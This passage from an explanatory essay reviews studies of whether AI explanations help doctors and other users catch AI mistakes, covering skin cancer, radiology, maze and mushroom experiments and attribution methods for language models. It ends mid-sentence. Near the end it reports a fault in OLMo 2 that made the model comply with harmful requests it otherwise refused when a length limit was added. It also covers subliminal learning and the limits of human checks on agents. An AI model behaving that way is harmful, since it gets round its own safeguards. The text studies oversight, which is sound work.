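The explanations did seem to affect how sure the geneticists were. When the AI was wrong, their confidence fell by 0.15 with explanations and by 0.06 without them, on a scale from −2 to 2. Their confidence also rose more with explanations than without when the AI was right. Sümer and colleagues conclude that the explanations prompted people to evaluate the false predictions critically. If so, the extra doubt wasn't enough to make them stick with the right answer. The doubt could still be useful in a clinic where a doctor can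 order a genetic test or ask a colleague, which the participants couldn't do.

### Explanations that name what they mark

In two experiments on skin cancer, the software listed features that dermatologists look for, such as grey patterns or black dots at the edge of a mole, and outlined where it had found each one. Doctors can check these intermediate conclusions against the image, so the explanations are closer than a heat map to the written reasoning that Spitzer and colleagues gave radiologists. The first version of the software also reached its verdict by a rule, diagnosing melanoma if it detected at least two melanoma features.

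Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, tested explanations of an AI's diagnoses with 116 clinicians. The clinicians diagnosed images of melanomas and harmless moles first without help, then with the AI's verdicts, and finally with both verdicts and explanations. Their balanced accuracy, which gives melanomas and moles equal weight, rose from 66.2% without help to 72.3% with the verdicts. Adding explanations raised it to 73.2%, which was not a significant improvement. When explanations were added, 52 clinicians improved, 34 got worse and 30 stayed the same.

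The clinicians agreed with the AI's wrong verdicts 63.0% of the time without explanations and 67.9% with them. This increase could be due to chance, since the interval runs from a fall of 1.2 points to a rise of 10.9. Overall agreement with the AI rose significantly, by 2.4 points, while accuracy rose by 0.9. By the formula above, the clinicians accepted roughly 1.7 more correct verdicts and 0.8 more wrong ones per 100 images. These figures are approximate because agreement and balanced accuracy weight the images slightly differently. They suggest that, with explanations, the clinicians accepted the AI's verdicts a little more often in general and were no better at catching its mistakes.

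The clinicians also did worse than the AI, which had a balanced accuracy of 81% on its test images. They may not have seen the same images, so the comparison is rough, but it shows no sign of complementary performance.

A second study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), found a clearer benefit. In it, 76 dermatologists each diagnosed 16 images. Their balanced accuracy was 79.9% with the AI's verdicts alone and 82.7% when explanations were added. The gain of 2.8 points was statistically significant but amounts to less than half an image per dermatologist. Accuracy rose for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and didn't change for 22.

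This gain is hard to interpret because every dermatologist saw the images first with the verdict alone and then again with the explanations. Some of the improvement could have come from taking a second look. Chanda and colleagues cite research showing that doctors remember few of the medical images they have seen, which makes a direct effect of memory less likely. But the dermatologists could also have been more careful, or more used to the task, the second time. A group that saw the images twice without explanations would have shown how much of the gain came from the second look.

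The second study also differed from the first in several ways at once:

- The AI was more accurate, with a balanced accuracy of 86.5% on its main test set.
- It showed only the explanation it was most confident about. In the first study, doctors saw every feature the AI had detected, including doubtful ones.
- The dermatologists only had to make a diagnosis, without rating their confidence and their trust in the AI for each image.

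Any of these could explain the better result. To improve accuracy, the researchers also gave the classifier a separate output for the diagnosis, so the diagnosis no longer followed from the listed features. This made the explanation less faithful, which matters more for debugging the classifier than for checking a single mole.

The study doesn't report how accurate the dermatologists were when the AI was wrong, but the published counts allow an estimate for the 25 who used a dedicated eye-tracking device. They agreed with the AI on 342 of 400 decisions without explanations and 355 of 400 with them. Their accuracy rose from 84.0% to 86.3%, or about 9 more correct decisions. If the AI gave the same verdicts both times, they accepted about 11 more correct verdicts and 2 more wrong ones. The accuracy gain in this smaller group was not statistically significant, so the estimate is uncertain. It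 suggests that the dermatologists improved by accepting more of the AI's correct verdicts, and that they did not catch more of its mistakes.

This kind of improvement still helps patients, because a doctor who wrongly rejects a correct melanoma verdict may leave a cancer untreated. But oversight needs a different benefit, and this one would disappear if the AI became less accurate, for instance at a new hospital.

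### Heat maps or similar cases?

A research group in Linz, Austria, compared explanations in a task where mistakes can be fatal: deciding whether a wild mushroom is edible. Participants used a fictitious app called Forestly, which showed a photograph, a ranking of likely species with percentages, and an overall edibility score. They then said whether the mushroom was edible and whether they would pick it. The app's predictions came from a real image classifier, and the researchers chose some correct and some incorrect ones.

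In the first experiment, reported in *Effects of Explainable Artificial Intelligence on trust and human behavior* (Leichtmann, Humer and colleagues, 2022), some of the 410 participants saw only the AI's classification, while others also saw a Grad-CAM heat map and the most similar photographs. Those given the explanations made significantly better decisions. The group repeated the comparison at an arts festival, where visitors searched an artificial forest for model mushrooms and scanned them with a tablet. *Reflections on a Transdisciplinary Study on XAI and Trust*, the group's own account, reports that explanations again significantly improved decisions among 328 visitors, although some of the earlier findings about trust did not recur.

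These two experiments couldn't show which explanation had helped, though many visitors said they had mostly looked at the similar photographs, and most seemed to have trouble with Grad-CAM. In a third experiment, *Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking* (2024) therefore tested the explanations separately with 501 people. One group saw only the verdict, one saw Grad-CAM maps, one saw only the most similar photographs, or nearest neighbours, and one saw a new kind of explanation that linked highlighted regions to concepts such as parts of a mushroom. The nearest neighbours improved decisions the most. The paper concludes that established methods such as Grad-CAM may help end users less than expected.

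The researchers had also judged in advance whether each explanation was reassuring or concerning. For example, a Grad-CAM map that highlights only the background is concerning because the AI seems to have ignored the mushroom. Photographs offered as similar could be concerning if their mushrooms look quite unlike the one in question. Explanations worked best when they were reassuring about a correct verdict or concerning about a wrong one. This was particularly true of nearest neighbours and concepts.

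*Reflections on a Transdisciplinary Study on XAI and Trust* provides the most direct evidence that an explanation can lead people to reject a wrong output, but it identifies only two mushrooms for which the AI was wrong and the nearest neighbours were concerning. People who were shown the nearest neighbours did much better on these two. Two photographs are too few to show how well the method works in general.

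The result also depends on how often wrong verdicts come with concerning explanations. The researchers chose their mushroom images from hundreds to include both concerning and reassuring explanations, so the experiment doesn't show how common each kind is in practice. If a wrong verdict usually comes with a reassuring explanation, people will accept more mistakes. Chapagai and colleagues' chest X-ray results give reason for caution, because their heat-map measure did no better than chance at the training hospital. A radiologist there who treated a map outside the chest as a reason for concern would have rejected right and wrong flags at about the same rate.

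Research with doctors offers some support for examples. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. In several of these studies, examples and concepts coincided with improvements in both objective measures and clinicians' opinions. Attributions more often improved opinions, but their effect on decisions and over-reliance was less clear.

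This result is compatible with Haag's finding that the type of explanation makes no significant difference, because Haag's interval for examples does not rule out a real advantage. Many of the studies in the review did not compare doctors with and without explanations, and Ud Din and colleagues call the evidence "methodologically fragile". Designers of checking tools could reasonably try similar cases before heat maps, but it is too early to say that similar cases reduce over-reliance among doctors.

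### Why people accept wrong answers anyway

One likely reason is that people look for evidence that confirms the output. In a 2024 paper, Chanda and colleagues describe how this could happen with a heat map. If the map highlights the lower left of a mole, the dermatologist looks there for signs of melanoma. If she finds one, she assumes that the AI used it and takes it as support for the verdict, though the AI may have responded to a surgical pen mark in the same area.

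Their data contain weak evidence of this. When clinicians and the AI agreed on a diagnosis, the clinicians trusted the AI slightly more if the features it listed matched the ones they had picked out in the first phase. The correlation was only 0.087 (1 would be perfect), so matching features can't account for much of their trust. Trusting an AI that gives the same reasons can be reasonable, but it is a mistake when the clinician and the AI have both misread the same feature.

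Another reason is that people don't always pay much attention to explanations. Chanda and colleagues mention an earlier large study of skin images in which doctors mostly ignored them. In the 2025 eye-tracking data, dermatologists looked more closely when they disagreed with the AI. With explanations on the screen, their eyes stopped at an average of 16.7 points when they agreed and 22.7 when they disagreed. The pattern was almost the same without explanations, at 14.2 and 19.6. The researchers suggest that agreement serves as a kind of validation, so people feel less need to keep looking.

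This is a problem for oversight because the most dangerous mistakes seem right at first. If a mole looks harmless to the dermatologist and the AI also calls it harmless, she has little reason to study the explanation and may miss a clue in it that the AI is wrong.

Having an explanation might also make an answer more convincing, whatever the explanation contains. In the 2024 study, trust in the AI rose by 17.5% and the clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by 12.3%, with no significant gain in accuracy. These results are consistent with that idea, but the phase with explanations came last and also showed how certain the AI was, so the increases may have other causes. Testing the idea properly would require a group that sees irrelevant explanations, such as heat maps from other patients. If that group's trust rose just as much, the content of the explanations couldn't be the reason.

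Explanations can also draw attention to the wrong information. Haag discusses a 2023 investment experiment in which explanations changed how much weight people gave to different facts and sometimes led to worse decisions. A heat map could similarly lead a radiologist to focus on the highlighted patch and miss a nodule elsewhere.

Low trust in an AI doesn't by itself stop people from accepting its wrong outputs. In Rainey and colleagues' experiment, trust in the AI fell during the study from 4.1 to 3.4 out of 5 among students and from 3.9 to 3.2 among qualified radiographers, but the students still moved towards the AI's wrong verdicts. A hospital therefore can't assume that its staff are catching the AI's mistakes just because a survey finds them sceptical of it.

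### Can anything reduce over-reliance?

Having people reach their own answer before they see the AI's did not prevent over-reliance among the radiographers or the geneticists. This approach is often suggested because it makes people examine the case properly and makes any disagreement with the AI obvious. When the AI was wrong, the geneticists ended up with 21 fewer correct answers per 100, even though they had already written down their own. The students' accuracy on such cases fell by almost 10 points.

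Deciding first may still be useful. Neither experiment had a group that saw the AI's answer straight away, and such a group might have done even worse. The procedure also creates a record of who changed a correct answer to a wrong one, which a hospital could use to find out how much harm the AI's mistakes cause. But it takes longer, because the doctor has to do the whole task herself before she gets any help.

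Teaching people how the AI works didn't improve their decisions in the one experiment that tested it, in which Leichtmann and colleagues gave half of the participants a short introduction to the technology behind the app. Participants who already knew more about mushrooms or AI didn't do better either. The introduction was general, and practice on cases where this particular AI tends to fail might work better.

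Another option is to show people how certain the AI is. For Chapagai and colleagues' classifiers, the distance between the output and the threshold predicted mistakes better than their heat-map measure did. But showing certainty only helps if people use it. In the 2024 skin cancer study, clinicians' average trust was almost the same when the AI reported high certainty (6.95) as when it reported low certainty (6.96). An AI can also be certain when it is wrong, as in Rainey and colleagues' example of an abnormal X-ray for which the AI was 99.3% confident in the wrong diagnosis.

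Showing fewer explanations may also help. Chanda and colleagues think the long lists of features in the first skin cancer study, some of them doubtful, may have confused people, and they got better results when they showed only the feature the software was most confident about. No experiment has yet compared the two displays directly. But a doubtful or odd feature could be what alerts a doctor to a mistake, and hiding it would make the explanation for a wrong verdict more convincing.

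The same researchers suggest software that offers more information when a doctor hesitates or looks at one area for a long time. This could help her resolve a disagreement with the AI, but it would probably miss many cases of over-reliance, because the dermatologists they studied looked longest when they disagreed with the verdict. To find those cases, someone has to examine verdicts that nobody questioned. A hospital could have a second radiologist read a random sample of the scans where the first one accepted the AI's flag, without seeing the AI's verdict or explanation.

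## Why do they help with some tasks and not others?

Explanations may add so little to average accuracy because most of them don't let a person verify the AI's answer. Fok and Weld, who proposed this theory, apply it to checking but not to debugging.

### The verifiability argument

The argument has four premises:

1. A person and an AI can do better together than either alone only if the person keeps the AI's correct answers and replaces some of its wrong ones.
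2. If she can't tell them apart, she can only accept everything, which gives her the AI's accuracy, or ignore the AI, which leaves her with her own.
3. An explanation therefore helps only if it gives her a better idea of whether this particular answer is correct.
4. Most explanations describe how the model reached its answer, and this usually doesn't show whether the answer is correct.

The second premise is true as stated, but people often have other ways to tell good answers from bad. Fok and Weld mention photographers who override a camera's automatic exposure in snow because they know it fails there. They claim that explanations rarely add much to this kind of knowledge.

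They defend the fourth premise with a film review that an AI wrongly labels as positive. The software highlights the opening sentences, which praise the special effects. These highlights may faithfully show what the AI relied on, but the review ends by calling the film terrible, and a reader has to read that far to find out. An explanation can also look bad when the answer is right. A heat map may show that a model relied on a hospital tag to diagnose pneumonia in a patient who does have it. A radiologist who rejects the model's diagnosis for that reason makes a mistake, and one who distrusts the map still has to read the X-ray from scratch.

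The same kind of explanation can work well on other tasks. For example, a highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopaedia is enough to settle where Einstein was born.

Fok and Weld support the theory with a table of 29 results from earlier studies. They judged that the explanation enabled verification in five cases, and in all five the person and the AI together beat both the person alone and the AI alone. They judged that it did not in the other 24. The pair failed to beat both in 21 of these, and in the remaining three it succeeded even when people saw only the AI's answers and its confidence. Most of the 24 used attributions. Written rationales enabled verification in four cases and didn't in three, so putting an explanation into words doesn't guarantee that anyone can check it.

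### A maze with the path drawn in

In one of the five successes, the AI says whether a maze has a way from the entrance to the exit, and highlights a path. A person can then check the answer by following the path to see whether it crosses a wall, instead of solving the maze herself. Fok and Weld compare the path to a certificate in computer science, which is evidence that makes the answer to a hard problem quick to check. For example, a computer can take an extremely long time to colour a large network with three colours so that no two connected points match, but it can check a finished colouring by looking at each connection once.

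The path through the maze is a highlight, not a chain of reasoning. It doesn't show how the AI found the route or which dead ends it ruled out, and an AI that got there by luck could have drawn the same line. The person can still check the path because she can compare it directly with the maze, using a rule she already knows. So a lack of reasoning steps doesn't always stop people from checking an answer. A heat map on an X-ray is also a highlight, but there is no rule by which a warm patch low in the lung makes "pneumonia" correct.

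Even in the maze, a drawn path can prove that there is a way out but not that there is none, since a path through a wall proves only that this path fails. A small change to the question can also remove the benefit. Suppose the AI has to say which of three exits is nearest, and draws a path to the one it chose. Fok and Weld expect that this wouldn't help much, and that showing the shortest path to each exit would. But the person would then have to trust that the other two paths are the shortest ones to their exits, which she can't tell from the lines.

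Being able to check answers quickly could make an AI useful even to a person who is more accurate than it is. Suppose an AI gets 70 of 100 mazes right, and a person working alone gets 80. If she recognises all 70 correct answers and solves the other 30 mazes herself at her usual 80% accuracy, she gets another 24 right, for a total of 94. That is 14 more than she gets alone, and she has only 30 mazes to solve instead of 100. If she accepts all the AI's answers, she gets 70.

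The 94 depends on two assumptions: that she recognises correct answers perfectly, and that her accuracy on the remaining mazes is unchanged. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, give a formula that relaxes the first. In the notation used earlier for accuracy, with $p$ for the share of the AI's answers that are correct, it is

$$p+(1-p)\,q\,h$$

where $q$ is the share of the AI's errors that she detects and $h$ is her own accuracy.

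| What the person does | Correct out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Accepts every answer | 70 |
| Solves every maze herself | 80 |
| Detects every error, solves those mazes at 80% | 94 |
| Detects half the errors, solves those mazes at 80% | 82 |
| Detects every error, solves those mazes at 50% | 85 |

She has to detect more than about 42% of the AI's errors to do better with it than alone. False alarms do less harm. If she also rejects 7 of the 70 correct answers and solves those mazes herself, she loses only 1.4 correct answers on average, though she does more work.

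The second assumption may fail because the mazes the AI gets wrong are also hard for her, or because seeing a wrong answer misleads her. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on 122 questions about which an AI had low confidence. Showing them the AI's two best candidates clearly raised their accuracy on the 46 questions the AI had answered correctly, but made no meaningful difference on the 76 it had got wrong. People who answered parts of each question without seeing the AI's answers didn't show this imbalance. Seeing wrong answers did lower accuracy among the geneticists that Sümer and colleagues studied, so 94 is best read as an upper limit.

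### When checking is worth the effort

The maze example comes from an experiment about effort in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022). The paper argues that people weigh the effort and benefits of engaging with a task against relying on the AI. On this account, an explanation reduces over-reliance when using it to check the AI's answer takes much less effort than doing the task. If reading the explanation takes about as much effort as the task, many people will skip it and accept the answer.

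Five studies with 731 online workers tested this. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI named the right one 80% of the time. When it was wrong, its path went through a wall. In small and medium mazes, highlighting the path made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong answers. In the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, people accepted wrong answers less often when the path was highlighted.

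Other participants, who got the same path in words ("left, up, right" and so on), accepted wrong answers more often than people who saw the highlighted path, and about as often as people who saw no explanation. The written version listed every move, but the reader had to trace each one on the maze. A list of steps therefore doesn't help if checking it takes as much work as solving the original problem.

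People also accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. In the last study, they were willing to give up more pay for a highlighted path in medium mazes than in easy ones, and more for a highlighted path than for a written one.

In an exploratory study, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong answer. This shows that people reject answers they know are wrong, but it has little bearing on real explanations, because software that could mark its own mistakes could also correct them. The ordinary highlighted path was also unusually helpful, since it exposed every error. Vasconcelos and colleagues note that real systems don't provide such perfect explanations, and that people may not be able to tell from methods like SHAP whether a prediction is true.

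Huang and colleagues' model shows why a sensible person may check less than her employer would like. If a check catches every error, her net gain from checking one answer is

$$(1-p)\,(v\,h-c_{\text{redo}})-c_{\text{check}}$$

Here $v$ is how much a right rather than a wrong final answer matters to her, $c_{\text{redo}}$ is the time it takes to redo the task, and $c_{\text{check}}$ is the time it takes to do the check. Suppose the AI is right 70% of the time and she is right 80% of the time. A right answer is worth 10 minutes of work to her, and redoing the task takes 3 minutes. Before subtracting the time spent on the check, her expected gain from checking is 0.3 × (0.8 × 10 − 3) = 1.5 minutes. She will do a one-minute check but skip a two-minute one, so a modest improvement in the explanation could change whether she checks at all.

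For a hospital that values a right answer at 50 minutes, the same check is worth 11.1 minutes. If the AI improves to 95%, even a one-minute check gains her only 15 seconds, so it is no longer worthwhile. The hospital would still gain almost two minutes. Huang and colleagues conclude that a better AI can lead some workers to delegate too much, without any bias or mistake on their part.

People may also skip easy checks if nobody else seems to be checking. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) simulated users who copy one another. Making checks easier didn't reduce the harm from over-reliance, because users still influenced one another, but making other people's checks highly visible led nearly everyone to verify. This was only a simulation, but it suggests that whether a department uses an explanation depends only partly on the explanation's design.

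### How much could an explanation add?

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, offer a way to estimate what an explanation could contribute before anyone tests it on people. They start from a decision, such as whether to order a biopsy, a fact that the person doesn't know, such as whether the patient has the disease, and a score $u$ for each combination of the two. They then calculate the best average score that an ideal reasoner could get from a given set of information $V$:

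$$R_V=\mathbb{E}_{v}\Big[\max_a\ \mathbb{E}\big[u(a,s)\mid V=v\big]\Big]$$

For each piece of information $v$, the ideal reasoner works out the probability of each state of the world $s$ and picks the action $a$ with the highest expected score. She knows exactly how the information relates to the truth, so nobody with the same information can do better on average.

Suppose half of 100 patients have pneumonia. Without any information about them, an ideal reasoner gets 50 right by giving the same answer every time. With their X-rays, she gets 90 right. The difference of 40 is the theoretical value, an upper limit on what any explanation could achieve, whatever its type.

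A radiologist with the films and the AI's labels gets 80 right. An ideal reasoner who saw only her verdicts could do no better than follow them, but one who also saw the films could get 10 more right. Those 10 are the human-complementary value. If radiologists who also see a heat map get 82 right, the behavioural value, the actual effect on people, is 2. A study that reported only the 2 wouldn't show whether the heat map was poor or there was little room for improvement.

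Guo and colleagues tried this with real chest X-rays and a decision about a biopsy for a heart problem. No doctors took part, so a set of rules applied to written radiology reports stood in for their decisions. The X-rays raised the score about 25% above the baseline. On their own, similar cases contained more useful information than LIME or SHAP attributions, but much less than the X-rays. None of the explanations added much to the stand-in decisions.

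The framework also leads to a surprising proposition. If software computes the explanation $Z$ from the input $X$ and the prediction $\hat{Y}$, then

$$R_{X\cup\hat{Y}\cup Z}=R_{X\cup\hat{Y}}$$

so the explanation adds nothing for an ideal reasoner. She already has everything that went into it and could work it out herself. The highlighted path is an example, because an ideal reasoner would see the way through the maze at once. A real person needs several minutes, and the path saves her most of that work. Explanations of this kind can only help people who find it hard to use the information in front of them, which is everyone who reads X-rays.

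### When the model itself is in doubt

The proof treats the explanation as a fixed function of the input and the prediction. This is reasonable when the model is settled and the unknown fact is the patient's disease. But a developer debugging a model is unsure about the model itself. Two models can give the same output for the same film but produce different heat maps, so the heat map can contain information that the film and the output do not.

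Suppose a developer knows that she has one of the two pneumonia models described earlier, with equal chances. Model A flags a patient only if they have both an opacity and a fever, while model B needs only one of them. If she sees only that the model flagged a patient with both, even an ideal reasoner in her place would be right just half the time. Plain gradients differ between the two models, so they would show her for certain which one she has, while Integrated Gradients with a baseline of (0,0) would leave her guessing. How much an explanation helps with debugging therefore depends on whether it differs between the models she is trying to tell apart. It also depends on what else she can do, since she could also identify the model by running it on the same patient without the fever.

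Guo and colleagues include an audit of this kind. They trained one language model on toxic comments and another on harmless ones, then randomly assigned one of them to each prompt so that the prompt could not reveal which model had answered. The explanations listed features found by a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a network's internal activity into separate patterns. Three features provided nearly all the information needed to identify the model. However, the simulated auditor, another language model, left most of that information unused and improved by only 2 percentage points with three features and 4 with five.

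### What the earlier studies look like in this framework

Guo and colleagues also reanalysed two older experiments. In one from 2019, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake, and in one from 2021, people judged whether reviews of books and beers were positive. Without explanations, people were poor at spotting fake reviews, so they had a lot of room to improve. They were already good at judging sentiment, and the explanations contained little information that they weren't already using.

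The effects on accuracy fit this difference. On the fake-review task, heat maps over the text raised accuracy by 10 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7 to 13), and showing similar reviews raised it by 8 (4 to 11). On the sentiment task, the effects of four types of explanation ranged from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 1. So a hospital could first test its radiologists without explanations, and skip a trial of explanations if there is little room for improvement.

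But heat maps that highlighted random words also raised accuracy on fake reviews, by 7 points (3 to 10). This is close to showing one group irrelevant explanations, a test the skin cancer studies lacked. Random highlights don't depend on how the AI reached its answer, so most of the gain from real heat maps may have had little to do with their content. Perhaps any highlighting made people more willing to accept answers from an AI that was better at the task than they were. We can't tell from average accuracy whether they also accepted more of its mistakes.

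Guo and colleagues reject Fok and Weld's theory as too narrow. A warning that the AI is unreliable on films from portable machines doesn't verify any single answer, but it could lead a radiologist to trust her own reading when she should. Similar photographs helped people judge mushrooms without proving that any mushroom was edible. Fok and Weld could reply that verification is a matter of degree, and that the warning and the photographs are weak forms of it. That is fair, but it makes the theory harder to test, because almost any useful hint could then count as partial verification.

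### Is the theory circular?

If we call an explanation verifiable because it helped people, then it is true by definition that verifiable explanations help. Fok and Weld admit that their theory "may appear self-evident", but answer that most research has pursued other goals, such as faithfulness. They also sorted the studies in their table themselves, after the results were published. The maze experiments are better evidence, because Vasconcelos and colleagues predicted in advance that a highlighted path would help more in harder mazes and that a written one would help less.

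A separate measure of verifiability would also help. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, propose one for written justifications. Raters judge whether an answer is correct, first from the answer alone and then with the justification. The score is their accuracy with the justification, averaged across four groups of answers defined by whether the answer was right and whether the first judgement was right. A rater who accepts every answer from a model that is right 90% of the time would be 90% accurate but would score only 0.5, the same as guessing.

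In a small test with 19 students and 40 mathematics problems, the students judged 83.6% of answers correctly without a justification and 80.9% with one. This suggests that a readable justification can fail to help even when the answer is definitely right or wrong. The test didn't measure effort, which matters in Vasconcelos and colleagues' account. A proper test of the theory would score explanations for accuracy and checking time with one group of people, then test whether the scores predict how well another group works with the AI.

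### Tasks without a quick check

Many of the decisions that most need oversight can't be checked when they are made, unlike a path through a maze. Psychologists who study groups distinguish intellective tasks, which have an answer that one member can demonstrate to the others, from judgemental tasks, which don't. Fok and Weld class predictions of reoffending and decisions about loans as judgemental. Nobody can check today whether a defendant will commit a crime next year, and the outcome depends partly on events that neither the judge nor the AI can foresee. Diagnosis falls in between, because a laboratory test may settle the question later. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) notes that in many settings where AI supports decisions, independent verification is effectively impossible when the person has to decide.

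This limits what the theory can offer more than it refutes the theory. The theory predicts that a better heat map won't make a loan decision as easy to check as a maze solution. An explanation may still expose an obvious flaw, such as a lung cancer model's reliance on a mark outside the lung, though Fok and Weld think such cases are rare.

A quick check can also cover the wrong thing. According to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, a human check is limited by what the person can observe. The survey describes a study of a coding agent whose reviewers saw only the program's output. Different faults in the code could produce the same output, so the reviewers couldn't tell where the problem was, and the agent never completed a full task.

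### Help that falls short of complementary performance

Complementary performance may be too strict a standard. If the AI is right 95% of the time and the radiologist 80%, a pair that reaches 90% fails to meet it but still serves patients better than the radiologist would alone. Fok and Weld accept that explanations could be useful where the law requires a human decision and the AI is better at the task, because explanations tend to make people trust the AI. But this is a problem for oversight, since the same trust leads people to accept the AI's mistakes.

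They also question whether accepting a wrong answer is always a failure. If a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999%, deferring to the AI is sensible, even when it turns out to be wrong. They would judge reliance by whether the person relied on whichever of the two was more likely to be right. This standard is fairer to the radiologist, but a hospital still needs to know how many wrong outputs she accepted.

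Accuracy also treats all mistakes as equal. Suppose a radiologist catches three cancers that the AI missed and wrongly overrules it on five healthy patients, who then have an unnecessary scan. The pair has made two more mistakes than the AI would have alone, but most patients would probably prefer the pair. Guo and colleagues' framework can account for this by scoring a missed cancer much lower than an extra scan.

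## What can they do for language models and agents?

A pneumonia classifier produces one score per X-ray, and attribution methods divide that score among the pixels. A language model that writes several paragraphs produces no such score to divide. Suppose a hospital uses one to answer questions about patient records, and a doctor asks whether a patient can take ibuprofen for back pain. The model writes six sentences, including "She should avoid ibuprofen because she takes warfarin." (Warfarin prevents blood clots, and ibuprofen adds to the risk of bleeding.) The information that she takes warfarin could come from her record, while the warning about ibuprofen could come from the model's training data. If the model is an agent, meaning it also takes actions such as searching databases or cancelling appointments, the cause of what it writes or does may be something it did ten steps earlier.

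### Which sentences in the record mattered?

Context attribution measures how much each part of a model's context, the text it receives along with the question, contributed to its response. In place of a classifier's score, it uses the probability of the response. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. *ContextCite* (2024) multiplies the probabilities of the tokens that the model actually wrote:

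$$p(R\mid C,Q)=\prod_i p(r_i\mid C,Q,r_1,\dots,r_{i-1})$$

$R$ is the response, $C$ the context, $Q$ the question and $r_i$ the $i$-th token. For a long response, the result is hard to interpret. A hundred tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give about 0.00003, and a change in phrasing can move this figure as much as a change in the medical advice. It is more useful to attribute one statement at a time, which the method also allows. *SelfCite* (2025) sets out the steps:

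1. The software divides the context into sources, such as sentences.
2. It makes copies of the context with randomly chosen sentences left out.
3. For each copy, it calculates how likely the model would be to write the original statement.
4. It converts these probabilities to logits and fits a linear formula that predicts them from the sentences that remain. A penalty pushes the weights of most sentences to zero.

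The weights are the attributions. This is essentially LIME with sentences instead of image patches. A simpler method, leave-one-out, removes one sentence at a time and records how far the probability falls.

The two methods can disagree when the same fact appears twice in a record. Suppose the patient's warfarin appears in her medication list and again in a letter from her family doctor. The statement has a probability of 0.95 if either mention remains and 0.05 if both are removed. Leave-one-out gives each mention a score of zero, and a doctor who saw those scores might think the model had made up the warfarin. Some of ContextCite's random copies lack both mentions, so it gives each a weight of about 2.9 logits if we ignore the penalty. But it would give the same weights if the model had needed both mentions, just as several methods gave the two pneumonia models the same scores.

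Running the model on dozens of altered records for every statement takes a lot of compute. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) trains a scoring function once, using the model's attention weights (numbers that control how much each token draws on earlier ones), so each new attribution takes little compute. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how many runs are enough to approximate all leave-one-out scores at once when the model meets a stability condition.

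Context attribution is more useful than a heat map on an X-ray for checking an answer, because the doctor can read the sentence it points to. If that sentence is "Warfarin stopped in 2021", she can see at once that the model misread it. A high score means that the sentence made the model more likely to write the statement, but as this example shows, the sentence may not support it. If no sentence has much effect, the statement probably came from the model's training, and the doctor should look it up elsewhere.

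### Matching text in the training data

The patient's record may not mention the risk of combining ibuprofen with warfarin. One way to find out where the model learned about it is to search the training data for the same words. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a tool that does this for OLMo, a family of language models whose training data the Allen Institute for AI has published. It searches 3.2 billion documents in five steps:

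1. It finds the longest passages of the response that also occur word for word in the training data.
2. It keeps the passages that are least likely to occur by chance, which tend to be long and contain unusual words.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each passage.
4. It merges overlapping passages and combines extracts from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by how well they match the question and response as a whole.

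The tool takes about 4.5 seconds to find web pages that share wording with a typical response, because its index is already in alphabetical order. When an OLMo model wrote that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", a user could open a web page with the same words and judge whether to trust that page.

The developers warn that a matching document isn't necessarily a cause of the output or evidence for it. A common phrase may occur in thousands of documents, and the model would probably have written the same thing without any particular one. An expert rated how on-topic the documents were for 98 conversations, from 0 to 3, and the top document scored 1.90 on average. The rating didn't measure whether the documents helped anyone judge a fact.

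Exact matching can also overstate or understate a match with the training data. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) notes that merging overlapping passages can produce a highlight that never occurs as a whole in the training data. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that OLMoTrace often failed to rank the true source of longer pieces of code first when the variables had been renamed. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) traced a model's moral judgements and found that 86% of the matching tokens were in the model's intermediate reasoning and only about 1% in the decision. The low share is unsurprising because a decision takes few words, but the matches do little to explain the model's decision.

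### Which examples changed the model?

Influence functions estimate causal effects, which text matching can't, but calculating them exactly is infeasible for large language models. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the Hessian in Koh and Liang's formula has about 49 billion billion entries. Some methods omit the Hessian and compare gradients directly, while others, such as EK-FAC, approximate it. A single training example's effect is also spread so thinly over the parameters that it is hard to separate from noise (*Where Did It Go Wrong?*, 2025). Long responses make this worse. According to *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation* (2025), the many harmless tokens in an unsafe response can obscure the few that matter.

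Subliminal learning shows why a causal method would be useful. It occurs when a language model picks up a trait from training data that has no obvious connection to that trait, so neither a text search nor a human reader would notice anything wrong. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) tested whether attribution could identify the responsible data in three models. Removing the tokens that EK-FAC ranked highest prevented a significant part of the effect, but two methods that compare gradients helped little. All three methods mostly did worse than one that needs other versions of the model that generated the data, which an auditor would rarely have. Removing whole examples worked less well than removing tokens.

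### A harmful habit in OLMo 2

Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, traced a fault that nobody had planted in the language model OLMo 2. The model sometimes complied with harmful requests that it otherwise refused when the user added a harmless instruction, such as "no more than 50 words". The fault arose in a late stage of training that used 378,341 pairs of responses, with one response in each pair marked as better. GPT-4o, another language model, had graded the responses.

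The researchers, who were not part of the team that built OLMo 2, compared the model before and after this stage. For a user's prompt $p$, they took the difference between the network's average internal activity for the new response $r_1$ and the old response $r_0$. They did the same for the better and worse responses, $r_d^+$ and $r_d^-$, in each training pair $d$. The score for a pair is the cosine similarity of the two differences:

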